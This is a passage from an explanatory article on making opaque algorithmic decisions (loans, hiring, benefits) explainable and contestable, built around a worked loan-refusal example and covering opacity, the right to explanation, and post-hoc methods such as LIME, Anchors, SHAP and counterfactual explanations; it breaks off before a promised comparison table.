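# Explaining opaque AI decisions and using logic to make them contestable

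## Opaque decision systems and what counts as an explanation

Lenders, employers, welfare offices and online platforms use computer models to decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a benefit or an account. Many of these models are opaque systems, meaning that the person the decision is about (the decision subject) cannot follow how the recorded facts led to the outcome, and often the maker cannot either. Most of the models only recommend a decision, which a member of staff then approves, but a refusal affects the applicant just as much. The research field that tries to make such systems understandable is called explainable AI, or XAI. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to a 2016 call for proposals from DARPA, the research agency of the US military. A related line of research also aims for contestability,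 which means that people can challenge a decision and get it reversed if it is wrong.

### From features to a decision

A model of this kind starts from features, which are recorded facts about the case, such as income, employment status, existing debt or credit history. Somebody has to choose which facts to record, and an unrecorded fact cannot affect the outcome.

The developer then collects past cases with known outcomes, say ten thousand former borrowers who either repaid or defaulted, and runs a learning algorithm on them. The algorithm looks for a formula that turns the features into a number close to the actual outcome. The chapter *Classification* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning gives least squares as a simple case. Let x be a borrower's features, y the outcome (1 or 0) and r(x) the formula's output. Least squares picks the formula that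 minimizes the sum of (r(x) − y)² over all past borrowers. For a new applicant, r(x) is the score.

Tajouri and colleagues offer a formula with only three features, in which a higher score means a worse risk:

score = −0.2 × income − 0.3 × credit history + 0.5 × recent defaults

The numbers in front of the features are weights, which the algorithm learned. Suppose income and credit history are measured as distance above or below the average. An applicant one unit below average on both, with two recent defaults, then scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.5. A large neural network also consists of weighted sums, but it feeds the results of some into others through many layers, with millions of weights or more.

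A lender turns a score into a decision by setting a threshold that separates approvals from refusals. Where the threshold should lie depends on what mistakes cost. Google Research's *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning* describes an imaginary bank that earns $300 when a borrower repays a loan and loses $700 when a borrower defaults. If the score is the probability p of repayment, a loan earns 300p − 700(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.7. A bank that only wanted to minimise the number of wrong decisions would lend to everyone above 0.5. An applicant with a 60% chance of repaying would therefore get a loan from the second bank but not the first, even though both use the same features, formula and score.

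The data cannot settle which bank is right. An explanation of the score alone leaves out the lender's choice of threshold. Tajouri and colleagues similarly point out that applicants told their income is "below the required threshold" may well not know who set the threshold or why it was set at that level.

### A loan rule and a refusal

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its proposals with a tiny loan model. Applicants count as continuously employed if they are employed and have had no career breaks, and the model gives loans to all of these applicants and no others. Adding two features, debt and a guarantor (someone who promises to pay if the borrower does not), gives applicants a second way to qualify.

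Suppose, then, that a lender's model takes in four yes/no features: whether the applicant is employed (E), has had a recent career break (B), has high debt (D) and has a guarantor (G). Whatever arithmetic goes on inside, its decisions come down to this:

**Approve if (E and not B) or (G and not D). Otherwise refuse.**

Ana is employed and recently took a career break. She has high debt and no guarantor. The lender refuses her. Her break was parental leave, but the model has no feature for the reason behind a break. Ana can see that she was refused, but she doesn't know the rule or which facts went into the decision.

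In principle, anyone with full access to a model that turns yes/no features into a yes/no decision could write it out like this, because the possible cases are finite in number. Four features allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 cases. Thirty allow more than a billion, which is why the written-out form of a real model tends to be useless as reading matter. (A plain weighted sum with a threshold, incidentally, cannot produce Ana's rule, in which the features count in pairs. A small neural network can, and so can a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes/no questions.)

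The rule uses three words from logic. "And" requires both parts to be true. "Or" requires at least one part to be true and allows both. "Not" reverses a statement, so "not B" is true of people who have had no recent career break.

A fourth word, "guarantees", has a stricter meaning here than in everyday speech. Some of the facts of a case guarantee the decision if every possible case that shares those facts gets the same decision, whatever its other features are. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, writes this condition in symbols. Let v be the case at hand, S a set of its features and κ the function from cases to decisions. Then S guarantees the decision if κ(x) = κ(v) for every case x in the feature space that agrees with v on S. The feature space contains all possible combinations of feature values, including those that no real applicant has ever had.

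Suppose a council grants a parking permit to every resident who is not behind on council tax, and to no one else. Being behind on the tax guarantees a refusal, so being a resident does not guarantee a permit, even if 99 residents in 100 get one.

### Where opacity comes from

Ana's ignorance could have different causes. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), the usual starting point for telling them apart, distinguishes secrecy, lack of expertise, and a computation too large to follow.

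Secrecy means that somebody knows the rule but withholds it. The standard example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is proprietary. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to account for it themselves. She suspects that many judges do not know this, though they would if they could see the formula.

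Readers who lack expertise may be unable to use a formula even when it is fully disclosed. FICO, the American credit-rating company, builds its credit models with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. According to Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, it chose the method partly because it is easy to interpret. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, also counts logistic regression among the understandable methods, but only for a person well versed in machine learning. He complains that consumers tend to get either too little (a notice that a "black box" was involved) or too much (formulas and weights that nobody connects to their situation).

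The remaining source of opacity is size. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that even an expert who can understand every part of a model may be unable to examine the whole, because it has too many connections and weights. Lipton offers a good test, which is whether a person could take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Ana could do this in a minute for the four-feature rule if the lender showed it to her, but nobody could do it for a network with a million weights. However, Lipton argues that a very long list of rules or a very deep decision tree can fail the test worse than a compact neural network does.

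The three sources of opacity need different remedies. Disclosure ends secrecy but doesn't address the other two. A consumer adviser can provide the expertise Ana lacks, but can't help when the model is too large to understand. In that case, the options are to use a smaller model from the start or to accept an incomplete explanation of the large one.

This is also why it helps to ask which kind of opacity a lender means when it says that its model cannot be explained. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) advises against taking such claims at face value. Decision-makers choose their algorithm and therefore how technically opaque it is, so the opacity may be partly a choice that is convenient for them. The more opaque model often performs only slightly better. Even when the computation really is hard to explain, the decision-maker can often disclose other information that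 helps others hold it to account.

Other papers divide opacity differently from Burrell. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) distinguishes "shallow" opacity, which is a matter of power, from "standard" opacity, which is a matter of how the system processes data. These correspond roughly to Burrell's secrecy and size. Its third kind, "deep" opacity, has no counterpart in Burrell. It concerns what information the data contain and what new methods or additional data may later reveal in them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) classifies opacity by who is trying to understand the system. Developers may be unable to interpret the computation, specialists in the field may not know what scientific idea, if any, lies behind it, and lay people may have no common-sense grasp of it. Burrell's division seems the most useful for someone in Ana's position, since it comes closest to showing her whom to ask for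 what.

### What an explanation can be about

If the lender agrees to explain, it could explain either her refusal or the model. A local explanation covers a single decision, such as that this application failed mainly because of a missed card payment and a low income. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all cases, for example, that recent defaults generally weigh most, then income, then the type of job. A feature that dominates overall may play no part in a particular case. An applicant usually wants to know about her own case. Leofante and colleagues give the global explanation to a bank manager or regulator, who reads the loan rules as a whole and notices that their definition of continuous employment makes no allowance for career breaks.

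An explanation of a model's decision describes the model, and Rudin stresses that it does not explain how the world works. Lipton retells a case from Caruana and colleagues, whose model predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This matched the records, in which patients with asthma had died less often because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. "Asthma lowers the score" is therefore a correct explanation of the model, but using it to decide who needs less care could endanger patients with asthma. Similarly, a lender can truthfully report that career breaks lower an applicant's score without having shown that people who take career breaks are worse at repaying.

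Tajouri and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which is a factual account of how a decision was reached, from a justification, which gives reasons that make the decision acceptable. In their loan example, the explanation is that the applicant's income is below the level required to cover the instalments safely. The justification is that this threshold is based on statistics and regulatory guidance, and belongs to a credit policy meant to protect people from debts they cannot bear. The distinction is harder to maintain than it seems, because the word "safely" in the explanation already carries part of the justification. A purely factual explanation would be only that the income was below the number in the model.

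Researchers disagree about what makes a justification good. According to Tajouri and colleagues, Henin and Le Métayer hold that a justification has to refer to a standard outside the system, such as a law or an ethical norm. Tajouri and colleagues drop that requirement. They treat a justification as part of an argument with the person affected, and consider it successful if it gives reasons that she can find reasonable even though the outcome goes against her.

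Their version has the merit of being addressed to somebody, but their own example shows a weakness. An employer's system rejects everyone who lives outside an affluent neighbourhood, and the employer says that it likes to hire locally to support the community. The rejected applicants may find this reasonable, even though the real motive is to keep out poorer or minority applicants. An outside standard doesn't fully protect against this either, because on their account a justification may invoke a norm that played no role in the system's design. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) had already observed that a justification gives reasons why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it.

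Górski nevertheless considers justification the higher standard in consumer credit, because technical accounts so often give the customer nothing to act on. He may be right about what customers need, but the hiring case suggests that they also need the factual account, if only to find out whether the stated reasons had anything to do with the decision. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) holds that a record of a decision must preserve both evidence of how the decision arose and the rule and authority that justify it.

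### "Explainable" and "interpretable"

The two most common words in the field, "interpretable" and "explainable", are used inconsistently. Rudin distinguishes them sharply. An interpretable model has a form simple or constrained enough for people to follow its computation, while "explainable" machine learning keeps the opaque model and adds a separate account of it, known as a post-hoc explanation. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin co-wrote, makes the same distinction. Its literature search still had to include "interpretability", because many researchers use that word for after-the-fact analysis of neural networks.

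Others distinguish "interpretable" from "explainable" differently, or not at all. Miller treats the two words as equivalent. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) reports a usage in which a rule is interpretable if we understand how it gets from observations to a response, and "explicable" if we understand which elements the decision rests on. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three camps: one holds that a model must be interpretable before it can be explainable, another holds the reverse, and the third uses the words interchangeably. In the interviews behind *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 participants from industry and academia thought the terms interchangeable and the rest did not.

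Some of this is just untidy vocabulary, but many papers also don't say precisely what their explanations are for. Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed 617 papers on explainability from leading machine-learning conferences and found that only 11% formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve. (A language model read the papers and agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers, so the figure is approximate.) Rudin's distinction matters most to a person in Ana's position. If her lender calls its system "interpretable", she still has to ask whether she can follow the rule used to refuse her, or only a description that somebody added later.

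## Why explanations matter for trust and accountability

Ana's lender could save itself trouble by telling her only that it refused her application. Philosophers who think this would wrong her usually appeal to trust, accountability, or her need to plan her life and speak up for herself. These arguments all conclude that people need explanations, but they support different kinds of explanation, not always one addressed to Ana.

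### Trust and track records

The argument from trust rests on the idea that reliance should follow reliability:

1. People should rely on a decision system only as far as they have good grounds to think it reliable.
2. Nobody can have such grounds without an explanation of how the system reaches its decisions.
3. So nobody should rely on a system that nobody can explain.

The weak point is the claim that only an explanation can supply the grounds. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes the usual alternative, testing the model, which doesn't require looking inside it. The developer holds back some past cases, trains the model on the rest and counts its mistakes on those held back. If it makes 200 mistakes in 2,000 such cases, its error rate on them is 10%, and its long-run rate is probably within about 1.3 percentage points of that.

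The estimate is only good if the test set is large enough and future cases resemble past ones. Lenders have trouble with the second condition from the start, because their records show repayment only for people who got a loan, but they use the model on everyone who applies. Huang and Grote add that the population may change over time, or the model may exploit a misleading pattern in the data. The pneumonia model exploited such a pattern when it rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Held-back records from the same hospitals contained the same pattern, so testing on them would not have caught the problem, and somebody had to look at what the model had learned.

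Some researchers therefore use explanations to look for such faults. According to Huang and Grote, others regard explanations as a sanity check at most, and think that cleaner data or automatic warnings about unusual cases work better. Whichever method is used, Huang and Grote expect specialists, rather than ordinary applicants, to audit a credit model. They compare this to public trust in science, where experts do the testing and everyone else is entitled to an assurance that the experts did it properly.

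The argument from trust is a good reason to let auditors examine the lender's model, but a weak reason to explain anything to Ana. A track record describes the model's overall accuracy, and a model can be right about 95 applicants in 100 but wrong about everyone who has just returned from parental leave.

### Answering for a decision

Accountability means that somebody has to answer for a decision, by giving reasons that others can examine and by putting things right if the reasons are bad. The argument for explanations is that institutions with power over important parts of people's lives owe them reasons for using it. An institution that cannot explain its system's decisions cannot give those reasons, even if the system is usually right, because overall accuracy does not explain why the system refused a particular person. The institution should therefore either explain the system or stop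 using it.

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) describes IMPACT, a complex proprietary model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to score teachers and help decide whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone able to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, reports the philosopher Seth Lazar's argument that the people who authorise a power must be able to find out whether those who hold it use it legitimately. On that view, the city owed an explanation to its voters as well as to the teachers.

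To serve this purpose, an explanation needs a justification. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that explainable AI methods usually leave out a system's rationale, even though it helps people judge whether to dispute their own outcome or the whole system, and therefore where to complain. "You recently took a career break" correctly explains Ana's refusal, but the lender only begins to answer for that refusal when it says why it treats career breaks as a credit risk and whether it meant to include parental leave.

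The best-known objection is that this asks more of machines than of people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, made it, and Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets it out in premises:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken.
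3. So the concern is mistaken.

Zerilli and colleagues cite plenty of evidence that human decisions are opaque. People often misjudge their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. A loan officer may rely largely on an impression formed in the first few seconds and on how well the applicant dresses. Judges give reasons, but they can reach a conclusion first and then look for a precedent to support it. Appeal courts also rarely overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was credible. The public seems to overlook much of this. Young (2022) reports work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object more to opaque algorithms than to opaque humans because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

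Zerilli and colleagues still favour some kind of right to explanation, and dispute only what it should contain. If Mary stays in on a Saturday night, we explain it by saying that she is saving for a house, without describing the state of her neurons. They think a lender should likewise say which factors counted and how heavily, but needn't explain the network's inner workings. They object to stricter demands, such as a House of Lords committee's view in 2018 that no AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life should go into use unless it can fully explain its decisions.

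Hill rejects the second premise. He argues that even if a machine can offer reasons as good as a human's, the processes that remain hidden are different. Hidden human processes evolved slowly and are similar across people, so we know roughly what they lead to. Opaque AI systems are built from many different datasets and for many different goals, and they change fast. Hill's example of discrimination is more relevant to consumer credit than his example of a machine that turns the universe into paper clips. We have long experience of how human lenders discriminate, but a model may discriminate in new ways that are concealed by a respectable list of factors.

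Zerilli and colleagues also consider the objection that one algorithm can make decisions about millions of people. They reply that a supreme court does too, and that the standard should depend on the stakes, not on who or what decides. That seems right, but a supreme court publishes its reasoning, while Ana's lender has not shown her its own. Asking more of humans would also remove the double standard between them and algorithms.

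### Planning and speaking up for oneself

Vredenburgh does ask more of humans. Her argument applies to any opaque institution, and she introduces it with an example that involves no computer, Kafka's *The Trial*, in which Josef K. never learns the charge against him or the rules of the court.

She borrows her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On his account, a right limits what decision-makers are free to do, and it is justified only if it protects a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protects that interest better than the alternatives would, and imposes a burden that everyone could reasonably accept.

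She calls this interest informed self-advocacy. It means being able to have a say in the rules, plan around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. She considers it important in institutions that give some people authority over others and that nobody can realistically avoid, including private institutions that control goods people can hardly do without.

Ana's case shows how planning depends on knowing the rule. She might guess that a guarantor would help and talk her brother into signing. But the lender's rule counts a guarantor only for applicants without high debt, so she would be refused again. If she knew the rule, she would pay down her debt as well as find a guarantor, or she would instead wait until her career break was no longer recent. Vredenburgh would have the lender also tell her what generally causes the outcome it cares about, in this case repaying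 a loan, because people need to know this to plan. Otherwise they may improve only what the model measures.

People often need an explanation to contest a decision, because evidence of wrongdoing, though less burdensome to provide, helps only those who can recognize it. Vredenburgh considers the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill jobs, took personality tests and was rejected every time. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that score alone. That evidence was enough for Behm, but most applicants have no lawyer in the family and wouldn't find a low score suspicious. To see a problem, they would need to know what the employer took the score to indicate, and why.

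The explanation needn't be very detailed. An Australian government system looked for people who had received too much in benefits by spreading their yearly income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a seasonal worker earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six. The system would count $1,000 of income in every fortnight, including the 13 in which the worker earned nothing and properly claimed benefits, and send out a debt notice. Once campaigners had publicised this method, people could correct such mistakes without an explanation of their own case.

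Vredenburgh raises a dilemma about cost. A short, general explanation is cheap but may leave out what the person needs. A detailed one is too hard for most people to understand, and tailoring one to each person would be too expensive. She answers that institutions should give their general rules and the reasons for them, and that people should have free expert help in using this information. Welfare caseworkers used to provide such help. When Indiana automated part of its welfare system, claimants received denials for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had anyone to call about which paper or signature was missing. Some systems will still be too complex for general rules to describe well. Vredenburgh thinks the right to explanation forbids using such systems to impose serious harms or withhold entitlements if people get no chance to learn how to comply, but allows rougher explanations when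 the systems hand out benefits.

Her critics think that explanations achieve too little to justify the burden of providing them. Huang and Grote summarise an argument by Grote and Paulo (2025) that laypeople lack the statistical literacy and knowledge of the field to interpret explanations of algorithms correctly. Taylor thinks that a useful explanation would identify the factors that made a difference to the decision, in a form that suits the person's purpose, and that this is difficult and perhaps impossible to extract from many opaque systems. She would rather judge such systems by their outcomes. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) go furthest, arguing in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than other ways of securing the same goods. They admit that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but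 consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

Providing free experts would address much of Grote and Paulo's concern, though somebody has to pay for them. Judging systems by their outcomes is a more serious alternative to explaining decisions. An auditor who compared approval rates for men and women might well notice that Ana's lender turns down many mothers and get the rule changed for everybody, which Ana could not hope to do alone. But a comparison of groups wouldn't show that a clerk had ticked the wrong box and recorded a career break Ana never took. Ana would spot that error at once if the lender told her which facts it had used.

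It is also hard to know how rare Karlan and Kugelberg's exceptions are. If only an explanation can reveal a certain kind of mistake, nobody can count those mistakes where explanations aren't given. Vredenburgh's argument seems strongest for high-stakes decisions, where it supports the quite modest demand that people be given the rule, the reasons for it and somebody to ask. She adds that people cannot use an explanation to overturn a decision unless there is an appeals process.

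### When explanations calm people down

Trust and accountability are both reasons to explain AI decisions, but they can conflict, because an explanation that makes people trust a decision may make them less likely to challenge it.

In a 2026 study, researchers from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had arrived at its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. UCD Smurfit School's press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives the results on seven-point scales. Confidence that the process was reliable, which the researchers call cognitive trust, was higher with an explanation (4.22) than without one (2.82). Emotional confidence was also higher with an explanation (3.60) than without one (2.72). The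 intention to appeal was 5.26 among those who got no explanation, 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it reached its recommendation.

These are sizeable shifts, although people with an explanation still leaned slightly towards appealing. Their intentions in an imaginary case may also differ from what they would do after a real one. The feeling that the court respected them accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. A court can show respect while getting the case wrong, so this kind of trust doesn't track reliability in the way the argument from trust requires.

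Whether fewer appeals are a good thing depends on who stops appealing. Suppose a lender refuses 100 people, 20 of them wrongly, and without an explanation half of the wrongly refused and half of the rightly refused would appeal. The invented numbers below show how two explanations could reduce appeals by the same amount but have opposite effects on mistakes.

| What applicants get | Appeals against the 20 wrong refusals | Appeals against the 80 correct refusals | All appeals |
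|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| An explanation that only reassures | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| An explanation that helps people spot mistakes | 15 | 25 | 40 |

The Dublin figures are averages over people who all imagined losing, so they don't show whether a lender's or court's explanations reassure people or help them dispute a decision. To find out, researchers would have to make some of the rulings wrong and see whether explanations led more of the people wrongly ruled against to appeal. A letter about how the lender trained its system on thousands of past borrowers would probably reassure Ana, while one that mentioned her career break would give her something to dispute.

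People also respond like this when no AI is involved. Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023) found that participants who had experienced a fair procedure trusted judges more and felt less inclined to protest against the ruling than those who had experienced an unfair one. The effect was weaker among participants who blamed their result largely on outside causes. Even an empty reason can make a difference, as in a 1978 experiment cited by Zerilli and colleagues, where people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the person added "because I have to make copies".

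In experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that ordinary people consider an AI judge less fair than a human one. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing, and also when its decisions were easier to interpret.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues showed 267 people a loan decision much like Ana's and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. Explanations made the information people received seem fairer to them, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. Both perceptions contributed to how fair they judged the decision overall. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. A lender that explains its refusals but hears no appeals therefore lacks something applicants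 value, whether or not the appeals would succeed.

Explanations may also affect the employee who approves the model's recommendation. If that employee agrees with the model even when it is wrong, which researchers call over-reliance, the human check is worth little. Earlier experiments often found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that people skip explanations that take too much effort to check. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze, helped by a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money a correct answer earned. Explanations reduced it when checking them was easier than solving the maze unaided. An employee who sees "refused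 because of a recent career break" can check it against Ana's file in a minute, but is unlikely to work through forty weights.

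## Explanations computed after the decision

If the lender's model is a large network, nobody can tell from its weights that Ana's career break counted against her. The lender can instead produce a post-hoc explanation by running a second program that feeds the model altered versions of her application and records how the output changes.

The best-known methods are LIME, Anchors, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. All can work by running the model without looking inside it, so they suit almost any model. They give four rather different explanations of Ana's refusal.

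### LIME

A model that is complicated overall may behave simply around one particular case, much as a short piece of a curve is almost straight. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this idea to design LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the application, changing some features at random in each.
2. Run the model on every copy.
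3. Give each copy a closeness weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. Find the weighted sum of a few features that best matches the model's outputs, counting errors on the closest copies most.

LIME chooses the simple formula g that minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all copies z, where f is the lender's model and π(z) is the closeness weight. This weight is usually exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original. When σ is small, only near-identical copies have much influence on g, and increasing σ gives more distant copies more weight.

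Ana's application has only 16 possible versions, so LIME could use them all instead of sampling. Suppose each difference from her actual application divides a version's closeness weight by three. The best-fitting sum then gives +0.23 to being employed, −0.70 to the career break, and −0.20 each to high debt and having no guarantor. A member of staff would reasonably conclude that the career break counted most against her.

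### Anchors

LIME's inventors later pointed out that a list of numbers doesn't tell the reader which other cases it applies to. If a model rates the review "This movie is not bad" as positive, LIME may correctly show that "not" raised the rating. A reader might then expect "not" to raise the rating even in reviews where it lowers it.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, therefore replaced the numbers with an if-then rule. The rule, called an anchor, uses a set of the case's own feature values. Its precision is the proportion of altered cases sharing those values that get the same decision, and this must reach a chosen minimum, such as 95%. Its coverage is the proportion of all altered cases to which it applies. Among rules that are precise enough, wider coverage is better.

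The program starts with an empty rule and adds one feature at a time, choosing the one that raises precision most. For large models, it estimates precision by sampling and draws more samples until it can identify the best candidate.

With all 16 combinations equally likely, the empty rule has a precision of 56% for Ana, because the lender refuses 9 of the 16. Adding the career break raises this to 75%. Then adding high debt raises it to 100%, so the program stops at "if the applicant has had a recent career break and has high debt, refuse". A rule using "recent career break and no guarantor" would also have a precision of 100%, but the program returns only one rule.

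An anchor also depends on which cases the program samples. Suppose it draws from the lender's real applicants, and only 4% of those with a recent career break have both a guarantor and no high debt. "Recent career break" alone then has a precision of 96% and counts as an anchor. But it doesn't guarantee a refusal, and Ana wouldn't learn from it that she could be approved despite her career break if she had a guarantor and no high debt.

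Anchors for a real loan model can be short. Ribeiro and colleagues used data from the website Lending Club to train a model that sums the results of 400 decision trees. For one loan, the anchor was that if the FICO credit score is 649 or less, the model predicts a bad loan. In their user study, people given anchors predicted the model's behaviour on new cases more accurately and with less effort than people given LIME-style explanations or no explanation.

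### SHAP

SHAP divides the credit for a model's output among its features. It uses a method that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley developed in the 1950s for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Because what a new member adds depends on who is already there, Shapley averaged each person's contribution over every order in which the group could have formed. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies this method to features. Marques-Silva, a severe critic of SHAP, counts it among the most successful methods in the field.

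The calculation needs a value for every group of features, including groups that leave some features out. SHAP uses the expected output:

v(S) = E[f(z) | z agrees with the case on S]

Let f be 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and let all 16 combinations of features be equally likely. Then v(S) is the approval rate among combinations that share Ana's values for the features in S. This rate is 7/16, or 0.4375, when S is empty. Fixing "employed" raises it to 0.625, adding the career break lowers it to 0.25, and adding high debt lowers it to 0. Adding the lack of a guarantor leaves it at 0.

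In another order the contributions differ. If debt comes first, it lowers the rate from 0.4375 to 0.25. The missing guarantor then changes nothing, employment raises the rate to 0.5, and the career break takes it to 0. The Shapley formula averages over all 24 orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the value of feature i, n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group S that doesn't contain i. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the career break, the calculation has eight lines:

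| Features already fixed | Approval rate before | After adding the career break | Change | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4375 | 0.25 | −0.1875 | 1/4 |
| Employed | 0.625 | 0.25 | −0.375 | 1/12 |
| High debt | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 1/12 |
| No guarantor | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 1/12 |
| Employed, high debt | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1/12 |
| Employed, no guarantor | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1/12 |
| High debt, no guarantor | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 1/12 |
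| All three | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1/4 |

Multiplying each change by its share and adding the results gives −0.349. The same procedure gives +0.109 for being employed, −0.099 for high debt and −0.099 for having no guarantor. Apart from rounding, the four values add up to −0.4375, the difference between Ana's refusal and the average approval rate.

Lundberg and Lee call this adding-up property local accuracy. They also require that a missing feature gets no credit, and that a feature's credit never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They prove that only Shapley's formula meets all three requirements once it is settled how to treat missing features, but there is more than one way to treat them.

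For a plain weighted sum with independent features, the calculation is easy. Each feature's value is its weight times its distance from the average. The risk formula with weights of −0.2 for income, −0.3 for credit history and +0.5 for recent defaults gave one applicant a score of 1.5. If the average applicant has half a default, the average score is 0.25. Income then contributes 0.2, credit history 0.3 and the two defaults 0.75, which add up to the 1.25 difference between the applicant's score and the average.

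Shapley values are harder to compute for other models because the number of groups doubles with each added feature, so SHAP programs estimate them. One common version, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but it uses closeness weights that Lundberg and Lee derived to make the fitted numbers equal the Shapley values. To fill in missing features, these programs often assume that features are independent. They rarely are. For example, a person's age limits how many years they can have worked.

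Employment has a larger SHAP value than debt in Ana's case, even though it can't contribute to a refusal under the lender's rule. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, object on logical grounds that SHAP can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. They blame the expected-value function, not Shapley's formula, and propose replacing that function.

### Counterfactual explanations

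Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another decision. This needs no division of credit among features. The program searches for the closest case to the applicant's that has the desired outcome. In symbols, it looks for the altered case x′ that minimises

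λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the actual case, y′ is the desired output and d is the distance between the two cases. The program raises λ until the altered case's output is close enough to the desired one.

The distance measure has to make changes in different features comparable. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies. If incomes typically differ from the median by £10,000 and the number of credit cards by one, then earning £10,000 more counts as the same distance as having one card fewer.

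Only one change would have been enough by itself to get Ana's loan approved: *if you had not taken a recent career break, we would have approved your loan.* If each change counts equally, the next nearest approval needs two changes, a guarantor and lower debt.

The nearest case isn't always the most useful one. Ana cannot undo her parental leave, so a lender might reasonably set the program to exclude past events. Her letter would then mention only the debt and the guarantor. That explanation would be true and give her something to do, but it would also omit the career break, the part of the rule she would be most likely to object to.

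### How well explanations match the model

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computed. Ribeiro and colleagues admit in the LIME paper that complete faithfulness is often impossible unless the explanation describes the whole model. They settle for local faithfulness, meaning that the explanation should match the model's behaviour near the case. (For Rudin, any mismatch is a reason not to use an opaque model for serious decisions in the first place.)

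We can measure the mismatch for Ana. If any result over 0.5 from the LIME sum described above counts as an approval, the sum agrees with the lender's rule on 12 of the 16 combinations, or 75%. Agreement rises to 93% if the combinations closest to Ana's count more, as they did when LIME fitted the sum. So the sum is a decent guide to the rule's decisions on applicants very like Ana.

One of the fitted sum's four mistakes would matter to Ana, though. If she had a guarantor and no high debt, the sum would give her 0.43, a refusal, while the actual rule would approve her. No weighted sum can reproduce that rule. Ribeiro and colleagues recognise that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest estimating how faithful each explanation is and showing the estimate to the user.

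An explanation that is faithful only to a model's behaviour also doesn't fully meet the definition. Two models could make the same decision in all 16 cases by quite different computations, and a method that only runs the models couldn't distinguish them. This may not matter much to Ana, since the lender would treat her the same either way, but it matters to a developer who wants to repair the model.

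### When methods disagree

The same method can also give different explanations of the same decision. The table shows five explanations of Ana's refusal, all correctly calculated.

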